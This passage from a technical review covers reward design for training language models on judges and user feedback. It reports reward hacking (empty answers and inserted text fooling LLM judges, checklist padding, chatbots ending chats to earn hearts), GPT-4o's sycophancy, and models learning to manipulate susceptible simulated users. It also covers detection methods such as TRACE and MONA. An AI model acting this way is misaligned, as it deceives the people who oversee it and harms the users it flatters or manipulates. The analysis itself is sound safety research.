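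The 2.5-point gap between the two best methods could easily be due to chance in a sample of 100 conversations, so the evidence that reasoning helped comes mainly from the log-probabilities.

The experiment used a weak judge. Gandhi and colleagues chose its two criteria because Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, agreed moderately well with people on them, with correlations above 0.5 on 50 examples. The small judge's scores also correlated above 0.5 with Claude's, but these two correlations do not guarantee that the small judge agreed with people. The exploits were less effective against Claude. Training with Claude as the judge was too expensive, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy trained that way would have found other exploits.

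Judge training worked better for LongNAP and HumanLM, which used stronger judges and limited padding. Their human raters also chose the prediction closest to what the person did or wrote, whereas Gandhi and colleagues asked raters which reply was more natural, and a rambling reply fails that test even if its content is right. Nobody has tested these differences separately, but together they suggest that judge training need not fail as badly as it did here.

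### Rewarding the probability of what happened

When the policy also writes out its reasoning, it first reads the conversation x and writes reasoning z. Software then appends the real reply y and computes the probability the policy gives it, p(y | x, z). The logarithm of this probability is the reward for the reasoning. GRPO compares a group of reasoning samples and makes the ones that gave the real reply a higher probability more likely. Ordinary fine-tuning also makes the real reply more likely after that reasoning.

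This doesn't maximize exactly the right quantity. The probability of the real reply is an average over all the reasoning the policy might write, and the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

log p(y | x) = log E_z[p(y | x, z)] ≥ E_z[log p(y | x, z)]

Suppose the policy writes two pieces of reasoning equally often, and they give the real reply probabilities of 50% and 2%. The logarithm of the average probability (26%) is −1.35, but the average of the two logarithms is −2.30. The training objective uses the second value, so it penalizes occasional bad reasoning more heavily than the true log-probability would. Tang and colleagues note that the two values are equal if all the reasoning gives the real reply the same probability. They also offer a closer approximation, which averages the probabilities over several pieces of reasoning before taking the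 logarithm. Using more pieces makes the approximation more accurate but the updates noisier, because all the pieces share one result.

The method requires the outcome in words and access to the policy's token probabilities, but not a judge. Sampling the reasoning takes most of the compute, since computing the probability of a known reply takes only one pass through the model. Tang and colleagues also avoid training an additional model to guess which reasoning would lead to the known answer, a step that other versions of this idea require.

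This reward is the log score applied to text. Its average is highest when the policy writes each reply as often as people do, so a vague prediction gets little reward unless people often say exactly that. For the computer user, the ideal policy would predict the video 40% of the time and each budget task 30% of the time. The sentence "she will carry on at her computer" would get almost no reward, because it doesn't appear in her activity log.

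The score's weakness is that it depends on the outcome's wording as well as its meaning. Suppose a policy is certain that the user will edit a chart, but the log could describe the edit in ten equally likely ways. The policy can give the recorded description a probability of only 10%, for a log score of −2.3. If every completion in the group loses the same amount to wording, subtracting the group's average removes the loss. But some reasoning may just help the policy predict the describing model's phrasing, and it would earn as much reward as reasoning that helps predict what the user does.

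The emphasis on wording may be why supervised fine-tuning did poorly in the LongNAP and HumanLM experiments. Fine-tuning is the special case of this method with no reasoning, and neither study tested the version that rewards reasoning according to the probability the model then gives the outcome. Gandhi and colleagues suggest applying the method to one person's messages and actions. Testing this on LongNAP's data and having people compare the predictions would show whether a judge is needed there.

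Training can also become unstable because the logarithm of a very small probability is a large negative number. Gandhi and colleagues limited the reward to stop such cases from dominating the updates. They found that a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model made training collapse, so they removed it. They also found that the instructions in the prompt had a large effect. They say these findings came from trial and error, not controlled tests.

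In mathematics, Tang and colleagues report that rewarding the probability of the known answer worked as well as checking the final answer. For long proofs, it led the model to assign higher probability to the reference proofs than supervised fine-tuning did. This is a limited success, because a policy can assign a higher probability to a correct proof without being able to write one.

### Misleading a judge that has the answer

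Even a judge that has the correct answer may approve a response that doesn't attempt the problem. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and made no attempt at a solution, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding them.

Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten kinds of empty answer, along with the questions and reference answers. On questions from many subjects, Llama-3-70B accepted 66% of the empty answers on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted about 1%. The rates also varied between question sets, so a low rate on one set doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

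Two smaller judges were retrained on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 solution openings that stopped before any substance and were labelled wrong. These judges accepted almost no empty answers, including kinds absent from the training data. The seven-billion-parameter version still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt also helped considerably, but asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority vote did not reliably help. Newer judges may resist these answers better, but developers can easily run the same test before training.

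#### Policies trained against reasoning judges

A judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit, but a policy may respond by learning more elaborate exploits. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this using a large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true standard. Smaller Qwen3 judges learned to reproduce its scores and then supplied the rewards for training policies to follow general instructions. The large model then scored the trained policies.

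The design comes from a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues, which found that when a model is trained against a learned reward model, the score used in training keeps rising, while the score from the better standard rises at first and then falls. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with judges that scored without reasoning. Larger judges of this type delayed the fall but did not prevent it. The table compares several small judges by their agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect agreement.

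| Small judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Did gpt-oss-120b also end up scoring the policies highly? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| The same, with written criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | No |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from rewards alone | 86.0 | No |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Yes |

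A judge's agreement on a fixed test poorly predicted the results of training with it. The 4-billion-parameter judge had the lowest agreement in the table, but policies trained using it scored far better with gpt-oss-120b than those trained using the 14-billion-parameter judge.

Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of the high-scoring policies and found that it consistently avoided the user's request and added text that misled the judge into approving. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target this behaviour did not stop it. The policy, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, also scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. The policy scored only 39.1% on Arena-Hard's difficult technical prompts, but another policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, reached 86.2% there,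 also by misleading GPT-4.1.

These judges had no recorded outcome to check against. If a log shows that the user edited a chart, a competent judge should give a low score to a prediction that avoids saying what she will do, because it has little in common with the log. A policy can still add text meant to influence the judge. Developers can make this harder by requiring a fixed format, limiting the length and showing the judge only the predicted actions.

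### Partial credit and judges that share the policy's weights

Scoring answers against a checklist gives the policy a new way to exploit the score. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes policies that wrote unnecessarily long answers to satisfy more checklist items instead of taking the steps that lead to the solution.

*Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that the average answer passed 8,192 tokens within 100 steps of training on checklist rewards. Training on verifiable rewards from the same starting point produced answers of about 6,300 tokens and a larger improvement. Most checklist rewards also fell between 0.3 and 0.7, which left little difference between completions for GRPO to learn from.

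*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off. Averaging a checklist of yes-or-no judgements reduces random error, but an answer that meets two of three requirements earns 0.67 even if only a complete answer is useful. The paper's proof that a checklist improves the update for incomplete answers holds only if those answers earn little partial credit. In practice, checklists raised accuracy by up to 11.1 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. If the judge penalizes padding, partial credit is often appropriate for predictions of behaviour, because an incomplete prediction can still be useful.

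Dash and colleagues also used the same model weights for both the policy and the judge. Training could then raise the reward by making the judge more lenient instead of improving the answers. After 400 steps, accuracy on IFEval had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1% while the measured reward had risen. They stabilized training by also teaching the model to judge labelled examples correctly and by penalizing it for approving too often. When a separate judge is practical, keeping its weights fixed avoids this particular failure.

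### Checks during training

A held-out judge, which scores the policy but never supplies its rewards, catches exploits that work only on the training judge. If the training score rises while the held-out score stays flat or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. But if both scores rise, the policy may have learned to mislead both judges. This happened in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where the held-out score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A sudden acceleration like that is a good reason to read the outputs.

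People found the problem in both main experiments, by reading outputs in one and comparing replies in the other. A small random sample is usually enough to catch a common exploit. If 5% of completions contain it, a sample of 50 will include at least one of them 92% of the time, but if only 1% do, the chance falls to 39%. Reading the completions with the highest rewards is more efficient, because successful exploits earn high rewards.

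Developers can also score stored predictions against outcomes recorded at moments other than the ones predicted. If a prediction scores almost as well against the wrong outcome as against the right one, it is either vague or worded in a way that exploits the judge, unless the person does the same thing most of the time. This check doesn't require a second judge, and it could expose text that misleads every available judge.

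Early stopping means ending training before exploitation outweighs real improvement. It could have helped with the judges that scored without reasoning, because the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b peaked and then fell. The training score doesn't show that peak, so developers need an outside measure to find it. If the policy also learns to exploit the outside measure, choosing the version with the highest score means choosing the one that exploits that measure most successfully.

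A penalty for drifting from the starting model seems to offer little protection. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the policies exploited it every time. They note that Gao and colleagues also found no measurable benefit by the better standard. The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, whether or not the change is useful. Measuring drift can still help detect extreme failures, since it rose sharply when the policy trained by Zhao and colleagues collapsed into empty answers.

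### Measuring how early the reward arrives

A policy can exploit a reward while its written reasoning looks sound. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called TRACE that doesn't rely on the content of the reasoning. The test is based on the assumption that an exploit usually takes less work than the task. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the policy to answer immediately and records the average reward at each point. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of these averages.

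| Share of the reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for an honest solution | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| Reward for an exploit | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.86 |

In this invented example, the honest solution needs most of its reasoning to earn the reward, while the exploit needs only a quarter. Wang and colleagues flag an answer if its score is higher than the starting model's average, assuming that the starting model has not yet learned any exploits.

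TRACE was tested on mathematics and programming tasks with planted loopholes. In one, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. TRACE was compared with a monitor, a language model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating, using the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most exploits and raises few false alarms. In one mathematics test, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 and the monitor about 0.7. In the corresponding programming test, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor below 0.1. Neither the length of the reasoning nor the drift from the starting model distinguished policies that exploited the loopholes from those that didn't.

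TRACE can't work when the policy writes no reasoning. One small model in the programming tests learned to skip reasoning altogether, so Wang and colleagues had to leave that model out of the comparison.

TRACE may also raise false alarms on predictions of behaviour, where an honest prediction can need very little reasoning. LongNAP kept most of its accuracy when Shaikh and colleagues trained it without reasoning, and someone who fills in surveys all day is easy to predict with little thought. As a policy learns a person's habits, it should legitimately earn its reward earlier in its reasoning, so the starting model's score becomes a poor threshold. A vague prediction would also earn its reward early, and TRACE alone could not distinguish it from a well-learned habit. Scoring the same predictions against other people's outcomes would help separate the two, because a vague prediction fits almost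 anyone.

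## Rewards from people's responses to the model's own output

A model's reply can change the person who reads it, which is a problem when that person's response is the reward. Suppose an assistant comments on a user's business plan and gets a point for a thumbs-up. It can get the point with useful criticism or with praise the plan doesn't deserve. If it gives the praise, it raises its reward by changing what the user believes about the plan. A more careful resolver would not help, because the user did press the button and the log is accurate in both cases.

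A user responds only to the reply she read, so her response can't score the other replies in a GRPO group. Developers can train on single replies, but then they have no other replies to the same prompt to compare. They can train a reward model to predict how people would respond to replies they never saw, though it may be wrong about text unlike its training data. They can also simulate users, but simulated users may behave differently from real ones.

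### Learning from the next message

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains an assistant while people use it. The system works with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer. After each turn, a server receives what came next, which may be the user's reply or the output of a tool the assistant called. A judge reads the assistant's turn and this later evidence, then votes on whether the turn succeeded.

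| What came next | Vote |
|---|---|
| The user says thanks or moves on, or a tool returns a result without an error | +1 |
| The user writes something unrelated that neither confirms nor denies success | 0 |
| The user asks for a correction, a repeat or a change, or a tool returns an error | −1 |

Wang and colleagues instruct the judge to treat every request for a change as negative feedback. This is often right, but someone who works through four drafts of a letter with an assistant may be pleased with all of them. More worryingly, a confident wrong answer can receive a reward of +1, because a user who doesn't notice the error moves on just as a satisfied user would.

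Each prompt has only one response, so there is no group average to subtract, and the vote is the advantage. An adequate reply to an easy request gets the full +1, even if nearly any reply would have satisfied the user. Over many turns this mainly adds noise, because the policy's other replies to easy requests also get +1.

A vote cannot convey how the reply should have differed. If the user writes "you should have checked the file first", the judge condenses the correction into a hint of one to three sentences. Software adds the hint to the original prompt, and a copy of the same model recalculates its token probabilities at each position of the old reply. Training then moves the policy, which will not have the hint next time, towards those probabilities. For a possible token v, the advantage is

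A_v = w_v · clip(log p(v | prompt, hint) − log p(v | prompt), −C, C)

where w_v gives more weight to tokens the policy was already likely to choose, and C limits the size of the change. Suppose the hint raises the probability of opening with "Checking" from 10% to 40%. The difference in logarithms is 1.39, which a limit of 1 reduces to 1. The calculation covers the policy's four likeliest tokens at each position, so a correction provides much more detail than a vote. Corrections are also rarer, since a user who writes "thanks, looks good" hasn't suggested any change.

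The judge writes three candidate hints, and the software keeps the one that changes the model's most likely tokens the least. A hint that would completely change the reply makes training unstable. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter policy, choosing hints this way reduced the average training needed from 16.1 sessions to about 12.5.

The personalization results all come from users simulated by the language model Qwen3-32B. It played a student who disliked typical AI formatting, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. These users brought school mathematics problems to a four-billion-parameter policy. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the policy's opening reply met the user's preference three times in a row. The table gives averages over the three users and five trials.

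| Method | Sessions, one model shared by all three users | Sessions, a separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and corrections | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Corrections only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory tool without training | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, another such tool | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining votes with corrections clearly helped. But with one user per model, as is usual for a personal assistant, training was no faster than giving the assistant a memory. Unlike training, which changes only the weights, memory tools make every later prompt longer.

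The preferences were also easy to satisfy superficially. The teaching assistant accepted any grading of at least 100 tokens, and a comment counted as friendly if it included a phrase such as "well done!" After training, one comment for the teacher called a routine conversion from days to hours "Brilliant work!" The simulated users were instructed to keep asking until they got what they wanted, and nothing the policy wrote could change what that was, so the experiment can't show whether the system would learn to manipulate a real person.

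Wang and colleagues also applied the votes to agents that received their next message from software. Adding the votes to the usual reward for finishing the task raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25 in a tool-use test and from 0.31 to 0.33 in operating a graphical interface. A program's error messages are harder to manipulate than a person's reactions, though a policy might still avoid errors by attempting less.

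#### Learning from the result of each action

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compare probabilities in a similar way but don't need a judge to write hints. Their method, TRIAL, adds the result of each action to the prompt and measures how much this changes the probability of the tokens in that action. Turns where the probabilities change more get more weight. For three equally long turns with average changes per token of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the weights are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a large change doesn't prove that the turn decided the final result.

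TRIAL keeps GRPO's comparison of whole attempts, with eight attempts per task. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with TRIAL succeeded on 75.2% of 500 test goals, compared with 56.4% for GRPO alone. TRIAL also beat GRPO in every other comparison, across two models and two environments. The eight attempts are possible because the shop can be reset to the same state, whereas a real user who has read one reply can't unread it before reading seven more.

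### Clicks on advertisements

Meta has trained models on responses from real people at a much larger scale. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a seven-billion-parameter model that suggests variations of an advertiser's text. The reward comes from the click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click.

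An advertisement's click-through rate depends on the picture, the product and the audience as well as the words, so the researchers used old advertisements that had run with several different texts and everything else unchanged. They formed about seven million pairs of texts, marked the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as better, and trained a reward model to pick it. The model was right for about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

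Random variation in the click counts probably explains part of that low figure. Each text needed at least 2,000 views to qualify. At a click-through rate of 3.1%, 2,000 views yield about 62 clicks, with a standard deviation of nearly eight, so two equally good texts can easily differ by ten clicks. A reward model that is right only slightly more often than chance can still help, because training averages its judgements over many texts.

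Jiang and colleagues then trained the policy with PPO, penalizing length and drift from its starting point. The reward model's score rose reliably, but after a certain number of steps the text became irrelevant or repetitive. They used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human preferences to choose an earlier version of the policy.

In a randomized trial from February to April 2024, 34,849 advertisers in the United States received either AdLlama or a model trained to imitate selected advertisements. After adjustment for differences between advertisers, the click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, an increase from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations, but no more advertisements.

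These two results are hard to separate. Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing variations more often, so some of the extra clicks could come from the system having more texts to choose from. The experiment measures the effect of offering advertisers a different tool, which is what Meta needed to know, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the writing's quality.

Jiang and colleagues describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but their analysis covers clicks, not purchases. They acknowledge that clicks are a proxy and chose them because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. A text that exaggerates an offer could attract more clicks without increasing sales. AdLlama had limited opportunity to learn such exaggeration from responses to its own texts, because it trained on a single round of old data and advertisers had to approve each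 text. They propose feeding the results of AI-written advertisements back into training. This would let the model adapt to new trends, but it would also let it learn whatever attracts clicks, including exaggeration.

### Hearts for a chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used reactions to replies from Meta's AI chatbot. Users could press and hold a reply to give it a heart, called a Love reaction, and did so for about 0.1% of replies. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a Love reaction. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in real Love reactions.

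That correlation comes from versions that had not been trained on the reward model. To test the effect of training on it, Han and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They fixed the weights for helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and varied the weight for predicted hearts. They then randomly assigned users to the three resulting models in an A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each model.

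| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | none | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts increased by 9.7% and 28%. The smaller gain is barely statistically significant, and its uncertainty is probably larger than reported because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one user may send many. The larger gain is convincing. But helpfulness fell by 16%, although the paper's introduction says it was maintained.

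The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often leave a heart when they finish a conversation, and replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average reply to receive one, so the policy learned to end conversations. Both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish.

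Goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts, though. If goodbyes remained twice as likely to get a heart, the extra ones would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users may have enjoyed those conversations more, but a heart doesn't measure the quality of relationship advice.

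The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the low scores. For future work, they suggest a stricter rule that counts predicted hearts only if a reply is already very helpful. This would stop a policy from making up for a useless answer with a warm farewell, as long as the helpfulness score is accurate.

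### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Users complained that the model had become sycophantic, telling them what they wanted to hear, and the company withdrew the update. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have combined to cause the sycophancy.

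The company believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, "had been holding sycophancy in check". Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' reactions give them 0.5 and 0.9. If reactions make up a share λ of the total, the honest reply leads by

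0.2(1 − λ) − 0.4λ = 0.2 − 0.6λ

The honest reply gets a higher total reward when λ is below one third. Above one third, training favours flattery, even though the honest reply's lead on the main reward is unchanged.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead with the release because users in A/B tests had responded well. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI describes its informal human checks as a way to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests miss. The testers had given such a warning, but OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B tests. The measures in those tests included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the kind of response that training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to please people would naturally do well on them.

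The episode is strong evidence that approval from real users can push a widely used model in a harmful direction. It is weaker evidence of how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and the explanation comes from OpenAI itself. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

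### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had described a more extreme version of the problem the year before, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on approval from simulated users, in tasks that included therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned approval. In one conversation, a model encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through his working week.

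Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, a model could learn to tell them apart and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. If manipulation wins over susceptible users but repels the rest, a model earns the most reward by manipulating only the susceptible ones.

| Policy | Approval from the susceptible 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Average approval |
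|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 40% | 40% | 40.0% |
| Manipulative with everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Manipulative only with the susceptible | 90% | 40% | 41.0% |

Selective manipulation earns the most reward, but it raises average approval by only one percentage point, so a developer who watches the average will hardly notice it. A small random sample of conversations could easily miss it too.

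Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using language model judges to filter out harmful conversations. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the models learned subtler manipulation. The simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour, so the study shows what models can learn from such users but doesn't measure how common they are among real people.

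Later evidence from real people supports part of this account. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with a language model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. Training on those ratings would therefore have rewarded the model for replies that made people less willing to reconcile. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model this way, so it is still unknown whether a model trained on such ratings would learn to single out susceptible people in ordinary use.

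### When a forecast changes the event

A prediction can also influence its outcome even if it was not made to win anyone's approval. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the general theory of predictions that change the data used to judge them, such as a traffic forecast that sends drivers onto a different road.

Suppose supporters of the bill give up when a widely read forecast calls it hopeless and work harder when its chances look good. If the published forecast is p, let the bill's chance of passing be

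q(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

The expected Brier score, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), then simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p (lower is better).

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of passing | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.28 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

Only a forecast of 40% remains accurate after publication. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the outcome reacts weakly enough to the prediction and the loss function is well behaved. In this example, a forecaster that starts at 70% observes that bills pass 55% of the time. It then publishes 55% and observes 47.5%, and its forecasts continue to approach 40%.

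But publishing 0% gives the best expected score, even though that forecast is 20 points too low and halves the bill's chance of passing compared with the accurate forecast. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule only if the forecast can't affect the event. Otherwise, it also rewards making the event more predictable.

Which of these forecasts training favours depends on how developers collect the outcomes. If they publish each completion's forecast for a different but similar bill and reward it according to the result that follows, the policy can learn that pessimistic forecasts get higher rewards. If they instead publish one separately drawn forecast and score the whole group against the same vote, no completion affects the vote used to score it. The update then favours forecasts close to the observed frequency, which moves the policy's forecasts towards 40%. This second method removes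 the incentive to influence the vote, although the published forecast still influences it.

#### An assistant that acts on its predictions

An assistant that carries out its own predictions has much more influence over whether they come true than most forecasts of parliamentary votes do. SleepWalk, a simple assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built on LongNAP, is one example. LongNAP predicts what the user will do, and an agent that can operate a computer does it.

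Suppose that at three in the afternoon a user opens a video 60% of the time and her budget 40% of the time. The assistant predicts the likelier action and opens the video. If she goes along with it on half of the afternoons when she would have worked on her budget, she now watches videos 80% of the time. The prediction is correct more often than before, although the model has no new information about her. If the model then trains on the log of her actions, it learns that she watches videos on 80% of afternoons.

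A prediction could in this way entrench the procrastination that Shaikh and colleagues warn about. They compare the problem to sycophancy in chatbots and to filter bubbles, in which social media feeds show people more of what they already look at. They suggest asking people about their values and using the answers to steer the model, as other researchers have done for social media feeds. The user might say that she wants to finish her budget before she watches anything. The assistant would then need to know both what she wants to do and what she is likely to do, but LongNAP's reward covers only what she is likely to do.

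Developers could also mark every action the assistant starts and leave those actions out of the training data. That isn't quite enough, because a video the assistant opens still affects what the user does for the next half hour. Developers could measure the assistant's influence more cleanly by stopping it from acting at randomly chosen times and comparing the user's behaviour then with her behaviour when it acts. The user loses some help during these periods, and habits she formed while the assistant was active will carry over into them.

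### Judging after simulated consequences

One proposed remedy is to delay the rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that people who rate an assistant's advice immediately are rating their own forecast of how it will turn out, which the assistant can influence. For example, a shopping assistant that conceals that a television lacks a feature may get a good rating from a customer who hasn't yet taken the television home.

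Their method simulates the consequences before asking for the rating. The customer, who may also be simulated, buys the television, finds that the feature is missing and then rates the conversation. The researchers tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Training on immediate ratings could raise satisfaction while leaving customers worse off, and using ratings given with hindsight reduced this problem. According to their analysis, hindsight can help even if the AI being trained generates the simulated consequences.

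The method uses predicted consequences instead of observed ones, so the policy can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. This matters little in the television example, because a product description lists the television's features. It matters much more for the user with the business plan, because there is no comparable record of how months of undeserved praise will affect her judgement. Hindsight also helps only if the consequences would change her mind. If the assistant has convinced her that every setback is someone else's fault, she may still give it a good rating after the business fails.

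### Limiting how far ahead the policy is rewarded

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) takes almost the opposite approach. It addresses multi-step strategies in which an early action looks harmless but sets up a larger reward later. In one experiment, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which has to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach the model to write easy tests. MONA instead rewards each step based only on its immediate result and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The model then earns no extra reward for writing easy tests when its program passes them.

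For an assistant, MONA would remove any reward for flattering a user on Monday so that she approves of its advice on Friday. The overseer could still approve of patience or a difficult question if it recognizes their value. But MONA gives up learning from later results that the overseer fails to foresee. An AI tutor whose unusual exercise improves a student's exam result two months later gets no reward for that result. MONA therefore relies on the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to escape by rewarding consequences.

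MONA also doesn't address immediate rewards. Praise for the business plan or a cheerful goodbye can get a thumbs-up within seconds. Shortening the horizon would leave both incentives intact unless developers also replaced the user's reaction with a better judgement of the reply. MONA therefore protects against a policy that gradually changes people for a later reward, but not against most of the behaviour seen in the Meta chatbot or GPT-4o.

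### Measuring longer-term benefit

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would revise its feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Meta's heart experiment shows why this is difficult. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. In their regression, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies that got a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of returning.

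Such a correlation doesn't show that hearts cause people to return, since people who like the chatbot will tend both to give hearts and to come back. Even if hearts did cause returns, the most successful model's increase in hearts, from about 0.1% of replies to 0.128%, would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%, according to the same regression. The reported A/B results count hearts and don't show whether more people came back.

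Training on retention directly would avoid relying on hearts, but Han and colleagues warn that signals so far removed from any single reply are much harder to model. A user may read hundreds of replies in two weeks, and they all get the same reward if she returns. Training on retention can also reward harmful replies. A lonely user may come back because the chatbot has helped him, or because it has discouraged him from calling his friends.

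Measures of benefit outside the conversation are harder to distort this way. Developers could check whether a student passed an exam, whether a buyer kept the television, or whether the user with the business plan still considers the advice sound six months later. These measures take longer to collect and yield less data, since most people won't answer a question after six months. Those who do answer may differ from the rest, and the results also depend on many things besides the assistant.

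These measures are more practical as a test of a finished model than as a reward for each reply. Developers can randomly assign users to the old model or the new one and compare the two groups months later, without working out which reply made the difference. The groups must be very large if the outcomes are rare or noisy. For example, if one click in 30 leads to a purchase, a company needs about 30 times as many ad views to measure a relative change in purchases as precisely as a relative change in clicks. Developers also have to delay the full release while they wait for results. OpenAI did not do this when its A/B tests looked good but its testers had doubts.
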